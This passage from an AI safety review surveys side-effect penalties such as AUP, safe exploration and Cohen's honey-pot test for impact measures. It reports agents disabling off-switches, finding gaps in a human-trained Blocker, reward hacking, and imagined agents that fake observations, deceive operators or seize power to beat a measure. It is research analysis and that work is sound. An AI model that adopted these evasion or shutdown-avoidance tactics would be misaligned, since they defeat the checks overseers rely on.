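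Turner and colleagues ran AUP in five gridworlds. Two resemble Box and Vase. In the other three, the agent can bump into a pacing person, stop a pallet on its way to a person, or disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline passed all five. With a starting-state baseline, the agent stopped the pallet. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled the switch. Relative reachability, tested with the inaction baseline and counting only losses, failed on the vase and the switch, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's design choices.

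The agent that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its gridworld, but a version without such a model disabled the off-switch. Both research groups reported only how agents behaved at the end of training, so the test results don't include what the agents broke while learning.

### Choosing the weight

The value of λ can determine whether an agent acts, as an example with invented numbers shows. An agent has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it can expect 10 units of reward on one and 8 on the other. A certain action lowers the 10 to 4, leaves the 8 unchanged, and gains 2 units on the task. PENALTY is |4 − 10| + |8 − 8| = 6. With SCALE set to 1 and λ = 0.5, the penalty term subtracts 3 units, more than the 2 gained, so the agent doesn't take the action. With λ = 0.2, it subtracts only 1.2, so the agent does.

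The agent's choice changes at λ = 1/3, the gain divided by the penalty. A tester would have to set λ above this ratio for every harmful action the agent might find, but low enough that the agent still does something worth observing. That requires estimating the gains and penalties before the test. If the same harmful action gained 4 units instead of 2, a weight of 0.5 would no longer prevent it. An untested model may also find ways to earn reward that its developer never considered, and the developer cannot estimate the gains and penalties for those. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on task reward would limit the possible gain, but the tester would still need to know the smallest penalty a harmful action could incur.

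A weight that is safe in one version of the formula may also be unsafe in another. With the SCALE from the experiments, the penalty for the action in the illustration would be 0.5 × 6/18, or about 0.17, and the agent would act. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops SCALE and averages the changes over the auxiliary goals. The penalty is then 1.5, and the agent still acts.

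The penalty's weight may explain a disagreement between the two sets of gridworld experiments. Krakovna and colleagues reported that the agent left the off-switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an agent using AUP with that baseline disabled the switch at their standard weight of 0.67, and left it alone only when the weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues picked a separate weight for each penalty in each gridworld. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. This is a reasonable way to compare formulas, but a developer has no such score for an untested model.

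Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the net reward is 1 − λ.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, repeated Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that this procedure can go straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one. Suppose that a useful action becomes worthwhile when λ falls below 0.35 and a harmful one when it falls below 0.33. A tester who lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.3 makes both worthwhile at once. Smaller steps help, but the tester does not know how small they must be.

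### Delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action only with doing nothing at that step. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for the damage.

The off-switch causes a similar problem. Turner and colleagues considered an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch, the value of this goal is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the value is only 1 lower. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250.

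The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation in which the agent does nothing for some number of steps. The penalty compares a rollout that starts after the action with one that starts after doing nothing, and the dropped vase breaks only in the first. But the agent needs a model that can predict these effects, and a comparison at one fixed step misses any that happen later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

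Even with a perfect rollout, a penalty can fail to make an agent prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close it. With the inaction baseline, the agent would have a reason to close the door, because the vase is intact in the world where it never left the house.

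Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), discussed a similar case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, in which a car keeps moving unless the agent brakes. If the car is heading for a pedestrian, the baseline includes the collision, so a penalty on all changes could discourage braking. Turner acknowledged in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, his commentary on his experiments, that a stepwise baseline can penalise a driving agent at each step for not crashing, but he blamed the choice of rollout rather than the baseline. Lindner and colleagues also wanted better rollouts, since an agent that does nothing after jumping cannot prepare to land.

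Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. According to Lindner and colleagues, an agent should undo the side effects of steps toward its goal, such as opening the door, but not the intended result, such as the rescue of the vase. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise baseline does not encourage it to undo either. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that the agent keeps earning as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues replied that such a reward could be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid shutdown.

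### Effects that the penalty cannot tell apart

Lindner and colleagues also imagined an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another a large amount of oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic reaction. Changing the penalty's weight λ does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one permits the toxic waste. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

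AUP offers a partial solution, since a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect which effects matter. But the designer must then specify what matters in all the situations the agent could face, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The problem is worse in chaotic environments, where nearly every action has a large measured impact. A high penalty weight then makes the agent do nothing, while a weight low enough to permit ordinary movement may also permit real harm if the measure cannot distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane. Better prediction does not solve this, because an agent that predicts more consequences also finds more to penalise. Lindner and colleagues, like Armstrong and Levinstein before them, suggested comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, but they knew of no concrete implementation.

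Doing nothing may not be safe either. If an agent takes over a moving car, the car can crash under both inaction baselines.

### Which faults matter in a test

Lindner and colleagues assessed penalties for agents that have to be useful. A developer who only wants to test a model safely can accept some of the penalties' faults.

Missing out on good side effects matters little during a test, since tests aren't meant to produce benefits such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Undesirable offsetting, in which the agent undoes its work to escape a penalty, is also mostly harmless. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks as it would have without the test. But the developer learns less from the test, because the agent may behave differently when the penalty is gone. An agent that does nothing is safe in most settings but makes the test useless, which gives the developer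 a reason to lower the penalty's weight.

Krakovna and colleagues found that penalizing an agent for changes from the starting state works well when the agent is the only source of change, which a developer can arrange in a closed simulation. Around other people or programs, the same penalty could make an untested agent interfere with them.

Delayed effects matter at least as much in a test as in ordinary use, because a developer who inspects the results when the test ends will not see damage that appears a week later. The toxic-waste problem is just as serious in a test, because the penalty can favour the more harmful of two plans. The off-switch matters most, since the developer must be able to stop the test. A temporary penalty has an advantage here. Counting gains as well as losses makes an agent less useful, but the developer can accept that for the length of a test.

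In discussing the door and car examples, Turner distinguished the aim of stopping advanced AI from seeking power on a catastrophic scale from the aim of preventing ordinary damage, such as broken vases or dead cats. He thought a clean solution to the first, if one exists, would not need information about what people value, while a full solution to the second would. A safe test depends mainly on the first. But he also pointed out that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's auxiliary values. In a 2021 addition to his commentary, he expected AUP to have trouble where an agent does not physically interact with nearby objects. This is a serious limitation for testing software agents, whose effects can be far away.

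### What later work changed

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has one if, when it has no task to do, it could score better on the side-effect term than by following the baseline policy. They then rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. They proved that this reward creates no incentive to interfere in a world without chance events. When there are chance events, the agent should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, and they did not know how to do this outside a simulation.

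The exact method avoided all side effects and interference in the environments where it could run, but it ran out of memory in a gridworld with three boxes. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per episode in that gridworld, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty. The approximation also interfered in about 5% of episodes in the Sushi environment.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) cautioned that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to that setting the following year. The basic design choices have outlasted the gridworlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative changes, although an AUP agent with a losses-only penalty had disabled its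 off-switch in 2019. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), about language models that call software tools, cites side-effect penalties as background but takes its training objectives from research on learning from negative examples. The choice of weight has changed more. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts the weight, λ, while the system runs, so the developer doesn't have to fix it in advance.

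## Whether limits protect the training run: SafeLife and Atari

The gridworld experiments measured how agents behave after training. Barnett's proposal needs a limit that protects the training run by preventing harm while the agent is still learning. A penalty can make the finished agent less harmful even if the agent broke hundreds of vases during training.

### Why a penalty works late

A penalty in the reward changes behavior only through learning, so it cannot prevent the first breakages. Suppose an untrained robot breaks a vase in half of its attempts and the developer updates its policy after every 100 attempts. About 50 vases break before the penalty has any influence, and the first update may reduce the breakage only slightly.

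*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about model-free agents, which learn from reward without a model that predicts the results of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. An agent with a good predictive model might avoid catastrophes it has never caused, much as chemists avoid a dangerous substance that has never harmed anyone. But the agent must first learn the model, preferably by exploring where mistakes do little damage.

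AUP adds a further delay because an agent without a ready-made model has to learn from experience how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals.

### The SafeLife experiments

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a larger test world in *SafeLife 1.0*. It is a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns points for creating cells in marked squares or removing red cells, and then heads for an exit. Green patterns are worth no points but are often fragile, so a careless agent tends to disrupt them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

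To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compared the board at the end of an episode with the board as it would have been without the agent. Random spawners leave no single correct board to compare with, so they ran both versions for another 1,000 steps and compared the average density of cells at each position. They used this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to do well on the test instead of learning general caution. During training they used a cruder penalty with a starting-state baseline. The agent lost λ for every cell that departed from its initial state and regained λ if it restored the cell.

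The table gives average results on 100 fixed test levels per task. Each figure is a fraction of the maximum possible for the level.

| Task and measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns: task performance | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Creating patterns: green damage | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Removing patterns: task performance | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
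| Removing patterns: green damage | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Creating, with spawners: task performance | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Creating, with spawners: green damage | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Creating, with spawners: yellow damage | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Removing, with spawners: task performance | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Removing, with spawners: green damage | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
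| Removing, with spawners: yellow damage | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

On the levels without spawners, a λ of 1.0 reduced green damage by 30% to 40% and lowered performance modestly. The penalty worked badly on levels with spawners. In the removal task, a λ of 0.5 raised yellow damage from 0.09, about the score that random variation alone produces, to 0.91. Average episode length rose from 131 steps without the penalty to 988. Every new yellow cell was a departure from the starting state, so the agent had a reason to destroy it. Krakovna and colleagues had found the same kind of interference on a smaller scale in their Sushi gridworld. A λ of 1.5 nearly eliminated the yellow damage, but the agent also nearly stopped working on its task.

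In a navigation task, where the agent only had to reach the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the completion rate from 64.0% to 6.7% without reducing green damage. The task was already difficult for these agents, which had no memory and easily got stuck in loops.

All these results describe agents that had finished training. During training, the penalty rose slowly to its full value, so it was weakest when the agent knew least. Wainwright and Eckersley also plotted side effects over a typical training run. Side effects were highest at the start, fell by 30% to 50% early on as the agent learned to concentrate on its goals, and then stopped falling although the agent became more efficient.

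### AUP with one random goal

In 2020 Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states rather than the dozens in the earlier gridworld experiments. They replaced the many auxiliary goals of those experiments with one. An agent first took 100,000 random steps to collect images of its surroundings. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers then trained an agent for a million steps to pursue this arbitrary reward, to learn the values that the penalty requires. Finally, they trained a new agent on the actual task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps.

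The baseline agent was trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. In an easy creation task, AUP caused 27.8% of the baseline's side effects after five million steps and earned more reward. In a harder version with more green cells, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. With spawners, it caused 39% of the side effects and earned 111% of the baseline's reward. In a removal task, it still caused three quarters of the side effects. A starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in the removal task and the harder creation task, but it earned less reward, and with spawners it usually earned none.

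Turner and colleagues were surprised that one random goal was enough, and that four or eight did worse. They suspected that destroying patterns reduces an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so the loss can be measured with almost any single goal. Each trial took 8 hours on a graphics processor with AUP and 6 without it.

The experiment offered little protection during training. No penalty applied for the first 1.1 million steps, over a fifth of the usual run. In the real world, this would mean letting one agent act at random and then training another to pursue an arbitrary goal without restraint. The penalty's weight then rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, reaching half strength about three million steps into the run. The researchers explained that an agent facing a large penalty too early would learn to do nothing, but a developer worried about harm during training would want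 the penalty to be strongest at the start.

Their learning curves show side effects throughout training, but the reported comparisons are of trained agents, with no total for the damage done during training. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which trained a separate safety agent in SafeLife, likewise reported side effects on test levels that the agents had not trained on. Turner and colleagues wrote that AUP "can still make expensive mistakes during training", but they expected it to be compatible with methods designed to prevent such mistakes.

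### Blocking actions in Atari games

A person who can block an agent's actions before they take effect can prevent harm from the first step. Saunders and colleagues tried this in three Atari games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, and when the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set it to err on the side of blocking, since missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a safe action.

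Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers picked events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment change of action can avert each of these, so the person had to recognise danger but did not need to play well.

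Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well.

The Blocker partially failed in Road Runner. An agent can gain points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level instead of facing the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting its training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but did not stop.

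For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with only a penalty after the initial period of human blocking. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them entirely. The researchers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns from new experience. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer receives the penalty that taught it to stay away.

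They tested this explanation by counting how often an agent under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe in Pong. During normal learning, it did so about 12 times per thousand episodes. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 3 per thousand, and to zero if the agent also always took its most probable action. A penalty can therefore fail late in training as well as early.

The Blocker does not depend on the agent's goals, so it is less vulnerable to Hubinger's objection that a trained model may not adopt the goal in its loss. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe even when the researchers had previously rewarded the agent for causing them. But in Road Runner, where the agent could gain from a catastrophe, it found a gap in the Blocker through random exploration. A more capable agent could search for gaps deliberately.

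Human labour is the main cost. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time, t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Supervision takes longer as the agent becomes safer, because catastrophic examples become rarer. With ρ at 100,000, collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated that supervision would take at least a year. The method also requires an environment slow enough for a person to intervene. Developers can slow down computer tasks, but the agent may then learn too slowly.

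An agent's behavior under blocking is also a poor guide to how it will behave without it. The Pong agent kept attempting catastrophes after it had mastered the game. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested what happens when a safety filter, which corrects proposed actions that would break a constraint, is removed after training. With the filter active, only 0.22% of training steps broke a constraint, and these violations occurred because the researchers had relaxed the constraints slightly to make training more efficient. The trained agents broke none in tests with the filter. The filter had protected the training run, but when the researchers removed it, agents from every training method broke constraints, including those that had also received penalties.

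### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the task from the limit. The developer defines a cost as well as a reward and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the policy's average total reward, and J_C(π) is its average total cost. Both normally give less weight to later steps. The limit d replaces the penalty weight λ and is often easier to choose because it is in the same units as the cost.

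In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed this as the standard way to study safe exploration. They expected training to move from simulation toward the real world, partly because people are hard to simulate. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, alongside the paper to encourage algorithms that are safe "even while learning". The costs in its successor, Safety Gymnasium, include touching hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

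Such costs bring back the list of forbidden effects that impact measures were meant to replace. A developer could use an impact measure as the cost instead, but the constraint would still apply to an average. Suppose that each broken vase adds 1 to the cost and that d is 1, ignoring the lower weight on later steps. A robot satisfies the constraint if it breaks one vase in every run, or if it breaks none in 99 runs and 100 in the next. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticised this equal treatment of rare severe events and frequent mild ones. They proposed recording the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps, because they argued that a long violation does more harm than several brief ones. That is reasonable for a robot that strays into a restricted area, but a single step can cause an irreversible catastrophe.

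The formula also doesn't require every policy tried during training to meet the limit. Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty and correct the agent by raising the penalty's weight, but only after measuring that the agent has exceeded the limit. Eckel and colleagues started this weight at 0 or 0.001, and several of their agents began with thousands of random steps.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep each successive policy close to the limit. Their algorithm changes the policy only slightly at each update and estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's experience. In theory, if the old policy meets the constraint, the new one satisfies

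J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ (delta) limits how far one update can change the policy, and γ is the discount factor. ε (epsilon) is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from using the new policy instead of the old one to choose a single action. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess could reach about 1,400 times ε in the worst case. The actual excess may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak for a developer who must avoid even one serious accident. It also requires a safe starting policy.

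These methods did not keep training safe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that Constrained Policy Optimization and two other conventional algorithms repeatedly broke the constraint in Safety Gym, especially early in training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) started with a strict safety constraint and gradually relaxed it. This reduced early violations, but the researchers still considered them inevitable with their model-free approach.

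### Safe exploration in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now protect a training run under stated conditions, but mostly in systems much simpler than the models developers worry about. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with safety guarantees still often struggle with complex tasks, and that the methods that can handle such tasks usually fail to ensure safety during learning.

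The SOOPER algorithm starts with a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or earlier data, that already satisfies the constraint. It also learns a model of the environment and tracks where its predictions are uncertain. Before each real action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the limit d, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The agent can try risky behaviour inside the learned model, where mistakes are harmless.

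Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode, with high probability. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. A developer testing an unfamiliar AI system may not be able to rely on either assumption. Wendl and colleagues list guaranteeing that an agent avoids particular states and learning without resets between episodes as open problems, and both matter if one mistake could be permanent.

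Other recent proofs also depend on what the developer knows at the start. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows, under its assumptions, that every policy executed in training meets the constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is a chosen failure probability for each. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 updates, δ must be below 0.00001. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees safe policies only after an initial estimation phase, which allows violations up to a fixed bound. Benchmarks have changed less. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium is still built around limits on expected total cost.

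In robotics, too, human operators generally still have to watch a learning robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The paper's learned intervention agent takes over much of this work, as the Blocker did in Atari, but a person can still take control if the agent fails.

Unlike the agents in SafeLife and Atari, language models already know a great deal when RL begins. They may avoid an obvious danger without first experiencing it, but their knowledge can also stop them from finding a safer way to act. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in gridworlds. In one gridworld, a shortcut crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The models went straight for the reward and never found the safe path around the tile, and using the larger model did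 not solve the problem.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) had more success by letting models reflect on repeated attempts and giving them a simple warning whenever they did something dangerous. The median number of warnings fell to zero in all five test environments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in four with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. But the models were warned only after they had acted, so this method also requires a setting where their first mistakes do no harm.

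## Cohen's proposal for testing an impact measure with bait

A developer who relies on an impact penalty to make testing safe needs to know beforehand that the penalty works. Trying it on a dangerous agent to see whether the agent stays harmless may itself cause a catastrophe, because nothing restrains the agent if the penalty fails. Car makers have an easier problem because they can crash-test their cars and then try new models on quiet roads, where a hidden fault usually leads to a few accidents and a recall at worst.

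Gridworld experiments avoid the danger because their agents are too weak to do harm, but these agents are also too weak to search for loopholes. Armstrong described a loophole in an early version of AUP. An agent could build a device that shows it exactly what it would have observed if it had done nothing. The penalty would then be close to zero, whatever else the agent did. Turner thought an additional check would prevent this by blocking any small action that doesn't help with the agent's task, since building the device would require at least one such action. Testing that check on a capable agent would be dangerous because the agent could do harm if the check failed.

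Michael Cohen proposed a way around this circularity in *Impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia*. The honey pot, or bait, is a large reward that the agent can collect only if the impact measure is faulty. It is meant to tempt an agent that can cheat the measure into trying early, while it is still bad at cheating.

### How the test works

Cohen's agent is myopic, which here means that it cares only about its reward over the next k steps. It normally earns between 0 and 1 per step, but it earns a much larger reward, B, for blowing up the moon. Any working impact measure should count that as a large impact. If r is the reward and i is the measured impact, the agent tries to maximise

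score = r if i < 1, and 0 if i ≥ 1

The cutoff matters because the bait is so large that it would outweigh an ordinary penalty, and the agent would try to destroy the moon even if the measure worked perfectly. Under Cohen's rule, a high measured impact cancels the whole reward, so the agent can collect the bait only by destroying the moon while the measure stays below 1.

Suppose k is 10 and B is 10 million. Ordinary work earns at most 10 points over the ten steps. If an attempt on the moon takes all ten steps and succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 10,000,000 × p, which exceeds 10 once p passes one in a million. (Cohen gives the threshold as 1 divided by the bait, without counting the steps.) The agent then makes an attempt that it expects to fail, because it loses at most 10 points by failing. With a bait of 10 billion, it would try at one in a billion. Cohen argued that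 a large enough bait makes the first attempt as poorly executed, and as easy to detect or prevent, as the developer likes.

### Why the agent must be short-sighted

An agent that cared about the distant future might wait for a better plan. If it expected its chance of success to reach 90% within a year, waiting would be worth about 9 million points, compared with 10 points for trying at the threshold. A failed early attempt might also lead the developer to shut the agent down. If the agent waited, the first attempt anyone saw would probably succeed. A myopic agent gives next year's reward no weight, so it has no such reason to wait.

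One commenter on the proposal suggested making the reward decline rapidly over time instead of cutting it off after k steps. With a cutoff at ten steps, a reward on the tenth step counts as much as a reward on the first, so the agent can spend nine steps improving its plan. If each step of delay halves the bait, waiting one step is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

A short horizon may not be enough to make an agent behave myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a button that takes 10 points from every agent acting after step 1,000. If pressing it also earns 1 point now, an agent that does not know which step it is on should leave the button alone when it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. The paper also discusses superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should expect to make the same choice and can therefore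 cooperate without communicating. An agent reasoning this way about its own later time steps might pass up a poor chance at the moon and leave the attempt for later, which would defeat the purpose of the short horizon.

The test also assumes that the agent's goal is the reward it is offered. Hubinger's objection to penalties in the loss applies to bait as well. A model with a different goal may have no reason to take the bait, and a deceptively aligned one may deliberately ignore it, so a faulty measure could pass the test.

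Another commenter described a danger of making the agent myopic. The agent might build a more powerful assistant that stays mostly aligned for k steps, perhaps because the assistant needs the agent's supervision. The assistant might then cause a catastrophe, which would not matter to the myopic agent. A good impact measure should discourage the agent from building such an assistant, but the developer cannot rely on that while testing the measure.

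### The assumption of gradual improvement

Cohen assumed that the best plan's chance of success would not jump from one in a million to 90%. If it did, the agent would skip the stage of making clumsy attempts. He thought gradual improvement was likely even without special effort. A developer could make it more likely by allowing the agent only a small set of possible observations, which limits how much new information it gets at each step. With 256 possible observations, it gets at most 8 bits per step. This cap does not limit what the agent can work out from information it already has.

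Cohen had in mind an ordinary RL agent that knows nothing at the first step and becomes more capable as it learns about its environment. A language model already has knowledge from earlier training, so its chance could be well above one in a million from the start, and its first attempt might be competent.

### What the agent's behaviour would reveal

One commenter welcomed the discussion of verification but objected that the test shows only what this agent does in this scenario, presumably under a special decision rule. It does not show how the measure behaves in general, whether it fails in other strange ways, or why the agent rejects a plan. If the agent leaves the moon alone, the developer cannot tell from its behaviour whether the measure is working or the agent has not yet found a plan with even a one-in-a-million chance.

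The commenter also doubted that a developer could reward the destruction of the moon itself, rather than observations that seem to show it. Many agents would get the most reward by quietly faking those observations for k steps, for instance by feeding false images to their own cameras. Faking them has little effect on the world, so an agent might do it even if the impact measure worked perfectly.

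This makes the warning signs ambiguous. If the agent does something odd but tolerable, it may be trying to fake the signal in a way that is unlikely to succeed, so the developer cannot conclude that the measure is faulty. A commenter argued that only intolerable behaviour would prove the fault, and a developer cannot safely wait for that.

Later work on myopic training has a similar limit. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner discussed MONA, a method that trains an agent to optimise one step at a time. The reward for each step includes an evaluation of its long-term effects, so the agent does not have to plan for them itself. This removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal now to earn more later. But Lindner acknowledged that the agent may still seek approval by bad means within a single step. Cohen's horizon has to be long enough for an attempt on the moon, so it would probably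 leave more than enough time to fake a camera image.

The test could also produce false alarms. A commenter asked why the bait should be worth more than 1, since the measured impact presumably scales with the chance of success. Suppose that destroying the moon counts as 1,000 units of impact and that the measure averages over possible outcomes. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success then scores 0.001, far below the bound, and the huge bait can make the plan worth trying even though the measure has calculated the average correctly. Applying the bound to the impact that actually occurs would avoid this, because destroying the moon would then always cancel the reward.

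### Whether the first attempt would be harmless

Another objection is that a better measure makes the first attempt more dangerous. An agent needs little skill to fool a crude measure, but perhaps only a very capable agent could fool a nearly accurate one. Such an agent's plan is more likely to be unexpected and unsafe.

In reply, Cohen defined t(p) as the first time step at which the agent's best plan for blowing up the moon has a probability p of success. A nearly accurate measure may delay when p reaches the threshold, but the plan the agent then starts is still likely to fail. This is true of the plan as a whole, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an agent that reaches the threshold later may have become much better at other things in the meantime, including deceiving people.

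It therefore matters how the plan fails. Cohen assumed for the sake of argument that killing everyone would be one step toward blowing up the moon. An agent could trick its operators and take over the world, then fail only to blow up the moon. He compared two plans that each have a one-in-a-million chance of achieving two difficult things in a row. One has a 50% chance of achieving the first and a 1-in-500,000 chance of achieving the second. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of each. He did not settle which kind of plan the agent would find first. He argued that if the overall chance drops to one in a billion, both separate chances should drop too, so a large enough bait should produce a plan that fails at both stages.

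That is plausible for an agent that starts out weak, because a larger bait makes the first attempt happen earlier, when the agent is still bad at everything. It is less convincing for an agent that is already good at manipulating people when the test begins. Such an agent may have a high chance of getting past its operators and a tiny chance of fooling the measure, and a larger bait only makes it willing to act on an even smaller chance of fooling the measure.

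In an extreme example from a commenter, the agent at first finds many plans with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, but rejects them because they are too likely to cause something that the measure would register. As it becomes more capable, it finds a plan that makes this risk small enough. The plan has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of destroying the moon and a 99% chance of causing human extinction, which the faulty measure does not register. If the bait were worth 10¹² points, the plan's expected reward would be 100, ten times the most that ordinary work could earn in the earlier illustration. The agent would almost certainly fail to get the bait, as Cohen predicted, but its attempt would very likely cause human extinction.

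### A button in place of the moon

The same commenter suggested replacing the moon with a button that sets off a ton of TNT in a desert. If the agent presses the button and the TNT explodes, the measure is bad. The test assumes that a good measure would prevent the explosion, and that pressing the button is very easy for the agent while getting the reward without an explosion is very hard.

The change solves the worst problem, because taking the bait now leaves a crater instead of destroying the moon. If the measure overlooks the explosion, the agent can take the bait without an elaborate plan, and the developer no longer depends on the agent's first attempt being clumsy. The agent also has less reason to fake the result when pressing the button is easier. The false alarms from averaging largely disappear too, since pressing the button almost always causes the explosion.

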